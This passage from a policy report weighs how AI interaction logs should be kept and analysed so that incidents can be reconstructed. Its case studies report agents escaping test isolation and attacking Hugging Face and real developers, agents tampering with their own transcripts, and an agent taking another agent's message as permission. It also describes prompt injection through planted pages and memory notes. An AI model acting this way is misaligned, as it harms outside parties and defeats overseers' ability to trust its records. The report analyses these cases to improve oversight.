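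Models come under a different part of the Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how their developers can comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET explains. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers that sign up to the chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. The law firm BCLP lists some of the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

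The code also sets retention periods much longer than six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must keep incident reports for at least five years and records of their safety work for at least ten. These documents cover models and known incidents, so neither period applies to an ordinary conversation that nobody has yet connected with an incident. Yet Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that developers cannot reconstruct an incident from information gathered only afterwards.

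The July 2026 regulation partly fills this gap. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which includes the best-known chatbots. It may order these providers to retain all data needed to assess whether they comply with the Act. This power resembles a preservation hold, except that the text does not require an incident or a suspected breach first. The Office could perhaps use it as a standing retention rule for a single company, though only for data relevant to the Act's own obligations. No comparable power would cover the travel agency's agent if the agency or a separate software company had built it on someone else's model.

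### One request and four companies

Recruitment is on the EU's list, so a hiring example shows what the log duty would do where it applies. Suppose that in March 2028 a hotel chain uses a new screening tool to rank applicants for a manager's job. The tool belongs to a small software company and sends each CV to a cloud platform, which runs a model from a large AI developer.

One applicant with 12 years' experience and a score of 31 out of 100 complains in June. The hotel can see her CV and the score, but not how the tool arrived at it. The software company finds that it sent both pages of the CV, including her management experience on page two, but the model's output was "no management experience listed". Either the platform's filter for personal data removed page two before the model received it, or the model received the page and failed to use it. Only a record of what the model received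 could show which happened, and the platform deleted that record in April.

| Company | What it can see | Duty to keep logs under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | The CV, the score and the recruiter's decision | Yes, as deployer |
| Software company | The prompt it sent, the answer it received and how it calculated the score | Yes, as provider |
| Cloud platform | The account, the time, the model version and the text that reached the model | No |
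| Model developer | How it trained the model, but nothing about this request | No |

Each company with a duty to keep records has complied, but the evidence is still missing. A law that covered only frontier developers would not help in this case, because the developer never received the request. In other arrangements, the developer runs the model itself and returns only a summary of the reasoning trace. A duty on the software company would then not cover the full trace, which only the developer has.

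The AI Act relies on contracts to close such gaps. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The software company could use this to demand that the platform keep its records for six months, but this provision does not mention logs, and a small customer may have little leverage over a large platform. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) developed a compliance checklist with a bank for almost exactly this situation. They found the same imbalance, with the company that builds the recruitment tool responsible for compliance but dependent on the model's supplier for technical information. The resulting gaps make it harder for the employer to oversee the tool, and ultimately affect the applicants.

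The companies at the top of the chain show little sign of solving the problem voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's clearly described ways to monitor or trace what happens downstream. The comparison does not cover internal practices, so other companies may do more than they have published.

Complaints also tend to reach companies that hold little of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The applicant complained to the hotel because it was the only company she knew of, but it had the least evidence. Her complaint is useful only if the other companies still have their records when the hotel passes it on.

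### Models on a user's own machine

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer receives neither the prompts nor the outputs, so it could not obey a duty to keep them. The EU's regulation makes this distinction in a passage about tools that generate intimate images. It suggests that providers with effective control over a system, for instance through a website, could track and report misuse, and that corrective measures should take account of open-source releases.

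A law could require the software that runs the model to keep a log on the user's machine. This might help a company investigate its own accidents, but a criminal could switch off the logging or delete the file.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, which narrows the gap. The host receives every prompt, as a developer does when it runs its own model, and there is no obvious reason to treat the host differently. A business that runs such a model on its own servers could also keep logs. The remaining gap is private individuals who run models on their own hardware. The AI Act does not treat them as deployers when their use is personal. If one of them used an agent to attack an airline, the airline's network log might be the only record, which is a good argument for keeping a broad rule on ordinary logs alongside any special rule for AI.

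### Foreign providers and small firms

An AI service can have millions of users in a country where it has no office. Any service provider with users in India must keep logs, according to CERT-In's published answers as reported by the law firm JSA (2022). The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU.

Enforcement is harder. The AI Office can ask a court to authorise an inspection where national law requires authorisation, but its officials may enter only premises in the EU. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover or income. These penalties are a serious threat to a large company with many European customers, but a small service with no staff or assets in Europe could probably ignore them.

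India gave small firms more time to comply. The directions were due to take effect in late June 2022, but CERT-In (2022) acknowledged in a later order that small businesses had asked for time to build the capacity they needed. Inc42's *CERT-In Extends Deadline Of Cybersecurity Directives For MSMEs, VPNs & Data Centres* (2022) reports that they got until 25 September. The EU's 2026 regulation lets small companies simplify their technical documentation but leaves the six-month log duty unchanged.

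Storing the records would probably take less work than securing them, finding the right one and proving that none are missing. The largest agent records in the security exercises described earlier were about 10 megabytes each. At that size, a firm whose agent handled 1,000 requests a day would collect about 1.8 terabytes in 180 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the gaps it expects in small deployers' compliance with the AI Act.

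A lawmaker could let a small firm meet the duty by having its supplier keep the records. The travel agency would then need a contract and a way to request its logs, but not its own secure archive. This works only if the supplier must offer the service and cannot delete the records early.

### A developer's own use of unreleased models

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, for example to write code or run experiments. During this period, there are no customers to report problems and no deployer has a second copy of the record. The AI Act largely does not cover this use, because it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

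Outsiders can still be harmed. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. In such a case, the developer built the agent, gave it the task and holds the only detailed log of what it did, so an investigator has to rely on records from a company with an interest in the outcome.

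The California and New York laws do cover internal use, since they apply when a model deceives its developer, which can happen without any outside users. They would be a natural place to add a log duty. The cost would be modest because companies already need such logs for their own monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe safety monitors that periodically review stored logs to find failures that real-time filters missed, and they cite OpenAI's account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Keeping these logs would also intrude less on privacy than keeping logs from a public chatbot, because most of the people in them would be the developer's own staff.

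### How wide to draw the line

A list of high-risk uses is a poor way to set the duty's scope for general-purpose agents. The same agent can book a flight, spend a customer's points and write to her employer, and nobody knows beforehand which of these will go wrong. The EU's list limits the burden and the loss of privacy by leaving out most of what people use these systems for.

A duty limited to large developers would be easier to enforce because it would cover only a handful of companies. Those companies also run many of the most widely used systems, so the duty would cover a large share of interactions. But it would miss the software company and the cloud platform in the hotel example, as well as any company that hosts an open-weight model but has not developed a frontier model of its own.

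Applying the duty to everyone would give the best coverage but also have the greatest drawbacks. If every shop with a chatbot had to keep six months of conversations, customers' secrets would sit in thousands of poorly protected archives. China and India can apply their rules so broadly partly because those rules mainly concern event records. A lawmaker who kept the same scope but added prompts and outputs would create a far more intrusive law.

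Misuse could also move to services without logs. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap and reliable methods, and a fraudster could easily switch to an unlogged chatbot if the law covered only a few large companies. Under a wider rule, the fraudster would need suitable hardware or a foreign service that ignores the law, though some would manage this. But the customer who lost her points and the applicant with the low score were using ordinary services for ordinary reasons, and people like them would not switch. Displacement is therefore a weaker objection to a log law if the law is meant to explain accidents rather than catch criminals.

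The most promising option is to place the duty on the companies that control the records. Any company that runs a model, or the software that turns a model into an agent, would have to keep the part of the interaction it handles, whether the users are customers or its own staff. This would cover the agent's provider in the stolen-points case, and both the software company and the cloud platform in the hotel case. It would exempt developers that only publish a model's weights, and people who run a model at home. The hotel and the travel agency would keep only what their suppliers cannot see, such as the recruiter's final decision.

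Such a rule would still cover many small companies, so a lawmaker might reasonably start with companies whose agents can spend money, send messages or change files on other people's systems. That would leave out companion chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves, where the conversation itself causes the harm.

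## What to record so that an incident can be reconstructed

Suppose a provider's network log shows that the travel agency's account called a model at 14:02, sent 38 kilobytes and received 2 kilobytes without an error. The log entry would look the same whether the customer had asked to move a flight or a thief had asked to empty her account, and it doesn't show why the agent did what it did next.

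Investigators cannot learn from a list of times and addresses why an AI agent acted as it did, which is often what people most want to know. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that one of the executives' questions was "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

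Two groups of researchers have listed records that might let investigators reconstruct an incident. Ezell and colleagues cover agent failures in general, while Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks.

### Working back from the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues start with what can go wrong and then ask which record would reveal it. One group of causes, which they call system factors, includes problems in the training data, the training method, the system prompt or the scaffolding. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users. The company suspected that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial individually. Saved conversations would show the flattery, but investigators would also need a log of the developer's changes to find the cause.

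A month later, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. Investigators can explain almost all of such an incident from a dated copy of the prompt.

As an example of contextual factors, Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. If the order database limits requests, the agent may fall back on generic advice. The customer would see an unhelpful answer whether the model or the database was at fault, and an investigator could rule out the model only by seeing the database's error message.

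Cognitive errors can occur at any step of the work. A coding agent adding payments to a website, for example, may overlook code that already does part of the job, or fail to grasp that a subscription means billing customers every month. It may choose to build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists. Or it may plan well and then leave out the code that handles errors. The shop owner may notice only that payments do not work, so the investigator has to follow the agent's steps to find the first error.

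The table lists the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, with the causes each record helps to test and related questions from the invented case of the stolen points.

| Record | Causes it helps to test | Question in the stolen-points case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Did the agency's instructions encourage the agent to spend points? |
| User's prompt and text from outside | Contextual | Was the request unclear, or did a web page contain an order? |
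| Logs of filters and other scaffolding | System | Did a filter examine the page and let it through? |
| Reasoning traces, answers and actions | All three | At which step did the agent depart from the request? |
| Metadata | All three | Which model version ran, and in whose session? |
| Design documents and change logs | System | Had the provider altered the filter that week? |
| Tool versions, permissions, states and errors | Contextual | Could the agent transfer points without approval? |
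| Model settings and access to the model | All three, mainly through replay | Does the agent do it again under the same conditions? |

Many agents contain filters as well as a main model, and some use a second model to check the main model's answers. If the provider saves only the main model's text, an investigator cannot tell whether the checker approved a harmful answer or never ran. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend saving the inputs and outputs of every component.

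Some facts about tools do not appear in an agent's log. Browser screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, and they may begin after someone has put items in the shopping cart. Ezell and colleagues therefore want the tool's state recorded before, during and after the agent uses it. They mention an agent whose changes to a user's computer left it unusable. The provider's log could contain every command, but the effects would depend on what was installed on the machine, which only the user might be able to report.

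Records should also include error messages. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers learned only later that error messages had shown the model where the test files were. Dubois and colleagues point out that this revealed to the model that it was in a test. Anyone who had discarded the error messages would have misread the results.

An investigator may also need records of the organisational context. Sidhu and colleagues include who approved a change to the system, which risks the company had accepted and how staff were supposed to escalate a warning. Without these records, an investigator can identify a faulty filter but not explain why nobody fixed it.

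### EchoLeak

Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could fill in part of each category for EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw. A system factor was that the scaffolding blocked neither the hidden instructions coming in nor the confidential data going out. The email that carried the instructions was a contextual factor. The researchers could not determine whether Copilot made the cognitive error of failing to tell the attacker's commands from the user's.

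The right fix depends on whether Copilot could tell the two apart, which the reasoning traces might show. If it could not, clearer marking of outside text might help. If it could, marking would do little, and Microsoft would need to change how the model responds to such commands or limit what it can access.

Ezell and colleagues also wanted the documentation of Copilot's defences and the log of changes that came with the patch. Without them, an outsider can confirm that Microsoft fixed the reported flaw but cannot judge whether a differently worded email would still work. This is a good reason to include change logs in the incident record. However, the researchers had none of the records they asked for, so EchoLeak shows which records were missing but not whether they would have been enough.

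### Memory, delegation and trust

The theft of the points could have begun three weeks earlier. In this version, the agent reads a hotel's web page with a planted sentence on it on 10 February and saves a note to its memory: "This customer keeps her points in account 5590." On 3 March it visits only harmless web pages, but it reads the note and transfers the points to that account.

The log of 3 March would show the note but not its origin. To find the hotel page, an investigator needs a record of when the agent wrote the note and what it had been reading. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend logging all reads from memory and all changes to it. Ezell and colleagues' list does not specifically require this. For an outside source with version numbers, Pustozerova and colleagues consider it enough to record the version number. They recommend a full copy if the source has no version numbers or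 if the agent can alter the memory.

The list draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It also covers delegation, where one agent gives work to another. The booking agent might pass the payment to a second agent with the message "The customer has approved all charges." If she had not approved them, the second agent would still have done what it was supposed to do, and its log would look fine. An investigator therefore needs the whole chain of requests, back to the person or agent that started it. The record should also include whose permissions each agent used, because an agent acting under the customer's account can do different things from one with its own account.

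A trust boundary separates the sources whose instructions an agent should follow from those it should treat only as information. The travel agency's system prompt is in the first group, and a fare-comparison page is in the second. If the provider has written the boundary down, an investigator can establish that the agent crossed it. Otherwise, the provider and the agency may argue about whether the agent was supposed to ignore instructions on the page. A boundary does not settle every case, since an agent can also carry out a dangerous instruction from a user it has good reason to trust.

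Pustozerova and colleagues repeatedly ask for both the system's design and what happened in practice. For example, an agent may have access to 20 tools but use only three. Its design may require a person to approve each payment, while a setting in the agency's account approves them all automatically. They also warn of failures in which every component works as expected but the interaction between components causes harm. Each component's log would then look normal, so the messages between components would be the main evidence.

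Low-level events can be hard to interpret. An investigator learns much more from "pressed Confirm transfer" than from "Click at 412, 660", but converting the second into the first is still a research problem. Clocks on different machines may also be out of sync. If the payment agent's clock is 40 seconds slow, its transfer can appear to come before the request for it. A shared request number in every entry would help investigators restore the order.

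The list is preliminary and based on expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory. Their most debatable item is authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent use an account. Recording these tokens helps to trace who did what, but stored tokens can be stolen. A provider could instead record an identifier for each token, which would usually serve the same purpose.

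### Why a reasoning trace can mislead

In the invented log, the agent's reasoning trace contains the sentence "A points transfer has to come before the rebooking" but does not mention the instruction planted on the fare-comparison page. An investigator who had only the trace would conclude that the agent misunderstood the airline's rules.

A reasoning trace can leave out the real cause of a model's behavior because of how the model produces it. The model generates the trace one word fragment at a time, like any other text, and selects each fragment through calculations inside the network. The written reasoning influences what comes next, so it is often informative, but nothing in the process ensures that it lists every influence or that a stated reason had any effect.

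Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2023 study that Ezell and colleagues cite. They gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and their explanations argued plausibly for that answer without mentioning the pattern. The experiment shows that a sensible explanation doesn't prove what caused an answer. It doesn't show how often current traces mislead, because the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

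An investigator can, however, test a stated reason by running the episode again.

### What a replay needs

To replay the theft, an investigator would give the agent the same request and web page, then repeat the test with the planted line removed. If the agent transfers the points in 40 of 50 runs with the line and in none of 50 without it, the line is very likely the cause, whatever the trace contains.

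The text of the conversation is not enough for this test. The investigator also needs:

- the exact model version, since an update can change how the agent responds to the same words;
- the settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word fragment, and the random seed, a number that can help to reproduce those choices;
- the system prompt and the scaffolding code, including any filters;
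- the contents of the agent's memory when the session began;
- the state of each tool, such as the customer's points balance, along with saved copies of web pages that may have changed since.

The replay has to use a copy of the airline's website, or it would transfer real points. Even with the right seed, small technical differences between runs may change the result, so one replay is weak evidence and running 50 gives better evidence.

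A version number is useful only while the model still exists, because nobody can rerun a deleted model, however complete the log is. Ezell and colleagues suggest that severe incidents could justify giving investigators secure access to the scaffolding code and to the model, including its inner workings. They cite the UK and US AI safety institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model as a precedent for this kind of cooperation.

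A model's system prompt and surrounding software can matter as much as the model itself. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems it should leave alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Investigators who replayed an internal test on the public version of a product could therefore mistake a dangerous agent for a harmless one.

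### The Medicare portal

Three incidents from 2026 show how much an investigation can establish from different kinds of records. In the dispute over the Australian Medicare portal, as of late September, outsiders had only the two sides' statements and archived copies of the website's code.

The portal's own network log could show whether the agent got around repeated refusals, as the prime minister said it did. A web server normally returns different status codes for refused and accepted requests, so a series of refusals followed by a success would support the prime minister's claim.

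The log could not show how the agent had interpreted the refusals. It might have treated them as a technical fault, or written in its trace that it lacked permission and then continued. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the text the portal returned, the trace and the task OpenAI had set. Nobody had made any of these public by then, so the agent's reasons remained unknown.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

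The Hugging Face case has a much more detailed record. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Records of those actions let the company describe the attack, which it disclosed on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

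Ordinary event records linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. A law that adds interaction logs should therefore still require companies to maintain network logs, because they identified the source in this case.

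To find out why the agents did it, OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

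These records supplied evidence on all three of Ezell and colleagues' kinds of cause:

- Contextual: no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Finding this required the results of earlier tests as well as the agents' transcripts.
- System: OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that, in one that contributed to the main model, agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it.
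- Cognitive: one agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated this as authorisation and continued.

The last example is also a failure at a trust boundary, since a message from another agent gave no real permission. An investigator needed both the trace and the messages between agents to see this, because the sudden change of course would have been hard to explain from the trace alone.

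Even with this much material, accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's summary partly supports METR's reading. According to the summary, most agents already had the right answer but continued because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have stopped an agent that already had one.

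The saved traces were valuable partly because OpenAI's monitors for reasoning traces did not run on these tests, so the company had to review the traces afterwards. OpenAI could also have lost evidence during an earlier repair, when it rebuilt an internal service that the agents had overloaded in early July. The rebuild cleared an earlier version of the message board, but staff had first preserved the old service's storage.

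Organisational records showed another cause, which no agent's transcript could have revealed. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

METR lists several gaps in its evidence. The data missed a small part of the activity, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of messages. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The first set of records was also incomplete, so OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to clarify how it had assembled the data and to provide more. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", an agent's name, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. A list of the agents and their names would have prevented the mistake.

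METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were always small and left a command in the record that differed from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. In either case, investigators should be able to compare the agent's transcript with a log from the tool it used, and proving that nobody has altered either one requires further safeguards.

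A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* raised two further objections. The first was that the researchers had no access to the model behind most of the activity, so they could not run controlled experiments on it. This objection is strong, because without that model METR could not test its explanation of the motive by replaying the episode. The second was that the researchers analysed the transcripts with a model that was involved in the incident. METR acknowledges that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

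### The UK institute's July test

The UK government's AI Security Institute had an advantage over the investigators in the other two cases because it had run the test itself. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using agents based on several models and giving them access to the live internet. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

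The institute had records of all the runs, so it could report both the number of incidents and the number of runs without one. Complaints from victims could not have supplied the second number. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one case an agent submitted malicious code to a software project and the developer refused it. Without the institute's records, that attempt might have looked like any other rejected contribution.

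Counts like these do not show why Mythos 5 attacked. It may have thought its targets were part of the exercise, or it may have recognised them as real and attacked anyway. The reasoning traces might contain a clue, but a stronger test would be to rerun the scenario and tell the model that its target is a real person with no connection to the exercise. If the model no longer attacked, it had probably mistaken the original targets for part of the exercise.

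A transcript alone could not show what would have happened under different conditions, because it records only what happened under one set.

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so fewer attacks in a replay might mean only that it had detected the test. More detailed logs of the original runs would not remove that doubt. An outside tester's transcripts also would not show which part of the model's training led to the behaviour, since only the developer has the training records.

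### Finding one record among millions

When a customer complains, her session may be easy to find from her account, the date and a conversation number. OpenAI lets users include such a number when they report a problem. Finding everyone else who encountered the same planted line is harder.

A search for "5590" would find exact copies of the text but miss versions with another account number. Dubois and colleagues describe this problem in their guide to log analysis. They read logs manually to find out why models were doing unexpectedly badly on security exercises, and saw that some had refused to do the work. They then searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but models refused in many other ways, and some avoided the task without declining it.

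The guide's seven steps are meant to avoid such errors. Investigators first decide what they want to know, then put the logs into a consistent, searchable form. They read a sample before automating anything, and turn the general question into signs they can look for. Then they build a scanner, check it against human judgement, and analyse the results.

A scanner can be a simple word search or an AI model that reads each record and applies written definitions. For the refusals, Dubois and colleagues defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Early versions of their scanner sometimes began to solve the security exercise instead of grading the record, so the team made the instructions clearer. The guide also recommends having the model cite the passage it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not there. It advises investigators to split up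 long records because a scanner can miss details in them.

Developers can combine both kinds of scanner. When Anthropic reviewed its security tests, it first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then examined the 9.2 million transcripts this search flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, but it does not prove that the scan would catch a different kind of incident. The UK institute's search for similar behaviour covered about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages.

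Suppose 50 of 10 million conversations contain the planted line in some form. A scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will flag 45 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. A second, more careful scan of the flagged conversations can reduce the false alarms, but it cannot recover the five cases that the first scan missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading a sample of the records that the scanner did not flag.

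The guide was written for researchers who study tests, and they mostly do not face the privacy questions that come with scanning the public's conversations. Its technical advice is still relevant to what a law should require. If providers save logs without consistent fields, or without ID numbers that link a session to its tools and sub-agents, investigators may be unable to find the evidence even when the logs contain all of it.

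### Three levels of record

Lawmakers do not need to require every field from every company. The two research lists and the three incidents suggest minimum, standard and full levels of record-keeping. The minimum level adds the model version and tool calls to event records like those in China's national standard. It is cheap and reveals relatively little about users, but investigators could not have used it to explain the motive in any of the three incidents.

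The standard record adds content and is the lowest level that can explain most failures. It suits tool-using agents and companion chatbots, where words alone may cause harm. Because it contains people's private messages, the case for requiring it depends on who may read it and how soon the provider must delete it.

The full record makes sense for agents that can spend money, work with other agents or change other people's systems, and for developers' tests of unreleased models. It is less of a burden than it looks, because a provider can store one copy of each version of a model, system prompt or filter and put only the version number in each log entry. Memory changes, tool states and messages between agents grow with use, and would account for most of the extra storage.

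| Level | What it contains | Questions it can answer | What it would reveal about the stolen points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Time, account, session number, model version, and the name and result of each tool call | Who used which system, and when? Which outside services did the agent contact? | The agency's agent submitted a points transfer at 10:42:07, and the airline accepted it |
| Standard | The minimum, plus system and user prompts, text from outside, reasoning traces, answers, full tool calls and results, and filter decisions | What did the user ask for? What did the agent read, and where did it go wrong? Did the same thing happen to others? | A web page contained a planted order, the agent followed it, and its message to the customer left out the transfer |
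| Full | The standard record, plus memory reads and writes, messages and permissions passed between agents, trust boundaries, tool states, model settings, change logs, and stored copies of the model and scaffolding | Where did a false instruction first enter? Who authorised the action? Would it happen again, and does the repair work? | Whether the agent still transfers the points when the planted line is gone, and whether a recent change had weakened the filter |

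## How long to keep the logs

Even a complete record is useless if the provider deletes it before anyone asks for it. Let T be the retention period and D the detection delay, both in days. A record survives if D is no greater than T, so the share of incidents whose records survive is

P(D ≤ T)

which is the probability that the delay is at most T. A lawmaker who knew the distribution of delays could decide what share of incidents investigators should be able to explain, and then work out the period.

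Suppose there are six incidents, all invented, with delays of 10, 25, 45, 90, 150 and 240 days.

| Retention period | Incidents whose records survive | Size of the archive compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| 60 days | 3 of 6 | 2 times |
| 90 days | 4 of 6 | 3 times |
| 180 days | 5 of 6 | 6 times |
| 365 days | 6 of 6 | 12 times |

Keeping logs for 180 days instead of 30 preserves the records of three more incidents. Extending the period to 365 days preserves the records of only one more and doubles the number of conversations in the archive.

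This assumes that each incident happens on a single day. If the conduct was spread over L days before its last act, the first record is already L days old when the last act takes place. The full record then survives only if

T ≥ D + L

Suppose an attacker spends 160 days feeding false notes to an agent that manages a company's invoices. The agent pays a false invoice on the last day, and the company notices 40 days later. Although the company has noticed the payment well within six months, the first note is now 200 days old, so under a six-month rule the provider may already have deleted the first 20 days of records. Those records could be the most useful, because they show how the attacker got in. Pustozerova and colleagues raise this problem with the EU's six-month minimum, which may expire before anyone recognises a compromise built up in small steps.

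The poisoned-memory version of the stolen-points case has the same structure on a smaller scale. The agent read the hotel's page on 10 February and transferred the points on 3 March, and the customer complained on 12 May. L is 21 days and D is 70, for a total of 91. A 90-day rule would have kept the record of the transfer but deleted the record of the hotel's page one day before the complaint.

D ends when somebody tells the provider to stop deleting, which may be well after the victim notices. If the travel agency had taken three weeks to pass on the complaint, that would have added 21 days to D. A duty to forward complaints quickly would shorten D at little expense, without requiring anyone to store more conversations.

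### What police requests suggest about the delay

Nobody seems to have collected many figures on how long AI incidents take to detect. The nearest large set of figures comes from telephone and internet records. An EU directive of 2006 required telecoms companies to keep metadata, such as the time, source and destination of a communication, for between six months and two years. The directive excluded content, and the EU's highest court annulled it in 2014. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) compiled the age of the data that authorities in nine countries requested in 2008.

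| Age of the data at the first request | Landline | Mobile | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Six months would have covered 86% of all requests but only 75% of those for internet records, which AI logs resemble more than they resemble phone records. Police asked for internet data later because, the European Commission explains, investigators often start with phone records, find a name, and only then ask which internet addresses that person used. Yet all five countries that set different periods for phone and internet data gave internet data the shorter one.

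The internet column also shows that the benefit of each added month of retention shrinks quickly. Each of the first three months covered about 19% of the requests, each of the next three about 6%, and each month from the seventh to the twelfth 3%.

These figures probably understate the need for old records. Operators in Cyprus had to keep data for only six months, and those in Denmark, Estonia, Spain and the UK for a year, so requests for older data were low partly because police cannot get data that no longer exists. The percentages also give every request equal weight, but the European Commission found that investigations of terrorism, organised crime and series of crimes tend to rely on older data. Complex financial crimes are often discovered only after several months. If incidents discovered late tend to be more serious, a retention period that covers 75% of incidents covers less than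 75% of the harm.

The table is also biased toward longer periods, because police often suspect a crime for weeks before they request a particular record, and an early preservation hold could have saved it in the meantime. So the table can't settle how long to keep AI logs, but it makes 30 days look very short.

### The Exchange Online breach

In May and June 2023, hackers whom US investigators linked to China accessed the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals through Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The State Department, which lost about 60,000 emails, noticed the intrusion on 15 June. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May. But according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the intrusion may have started earlier, and the start date is uncertain because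 the standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days.

The hackers were still reading email when the State Department noticed the intrusion, which had already lasted at least 31 days. The standard retention period was 30 days. Even when an intrusion is discovered in progress, the logs of its beginning can therefore already be gone.

A larger gap concerned the key the hackers had used. Microsoft had created it in 2016 to sign the digital tokens that let people into their accounts, and anyone who had it could forge such tokens. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It had no logs showing this, and it corrected the explanation in March 2024. By the end of the inquiry, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

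Microsoft suspected a link to the same group's earlier intrusion, which ended in August 2021. If the key leaked then, the relevant records were about 22 months old by June 2023, and neither a six-month nor a one-year rule would have preserved them. Logs for some systems therefore need to be kept much longer. At an AI company, those systems might be the servers that hold its models' weights or its own signing keys. Access logs for those servers mostly concern staff, so keeping them for several years would have little effect on users' privacy.

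The State Department discovered the breach through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks who opens items in a mailbox. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) reports that the entries contained an unexpected application identifier. The department had written its own alert for the log, which Microsoft provided only to customers of its premium service. Practical 365's *Penetration of Corporate User Account Led to Data Loss and Exploitation* reports that Microsoft later decided to move some of its paid audit features into the standard service. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

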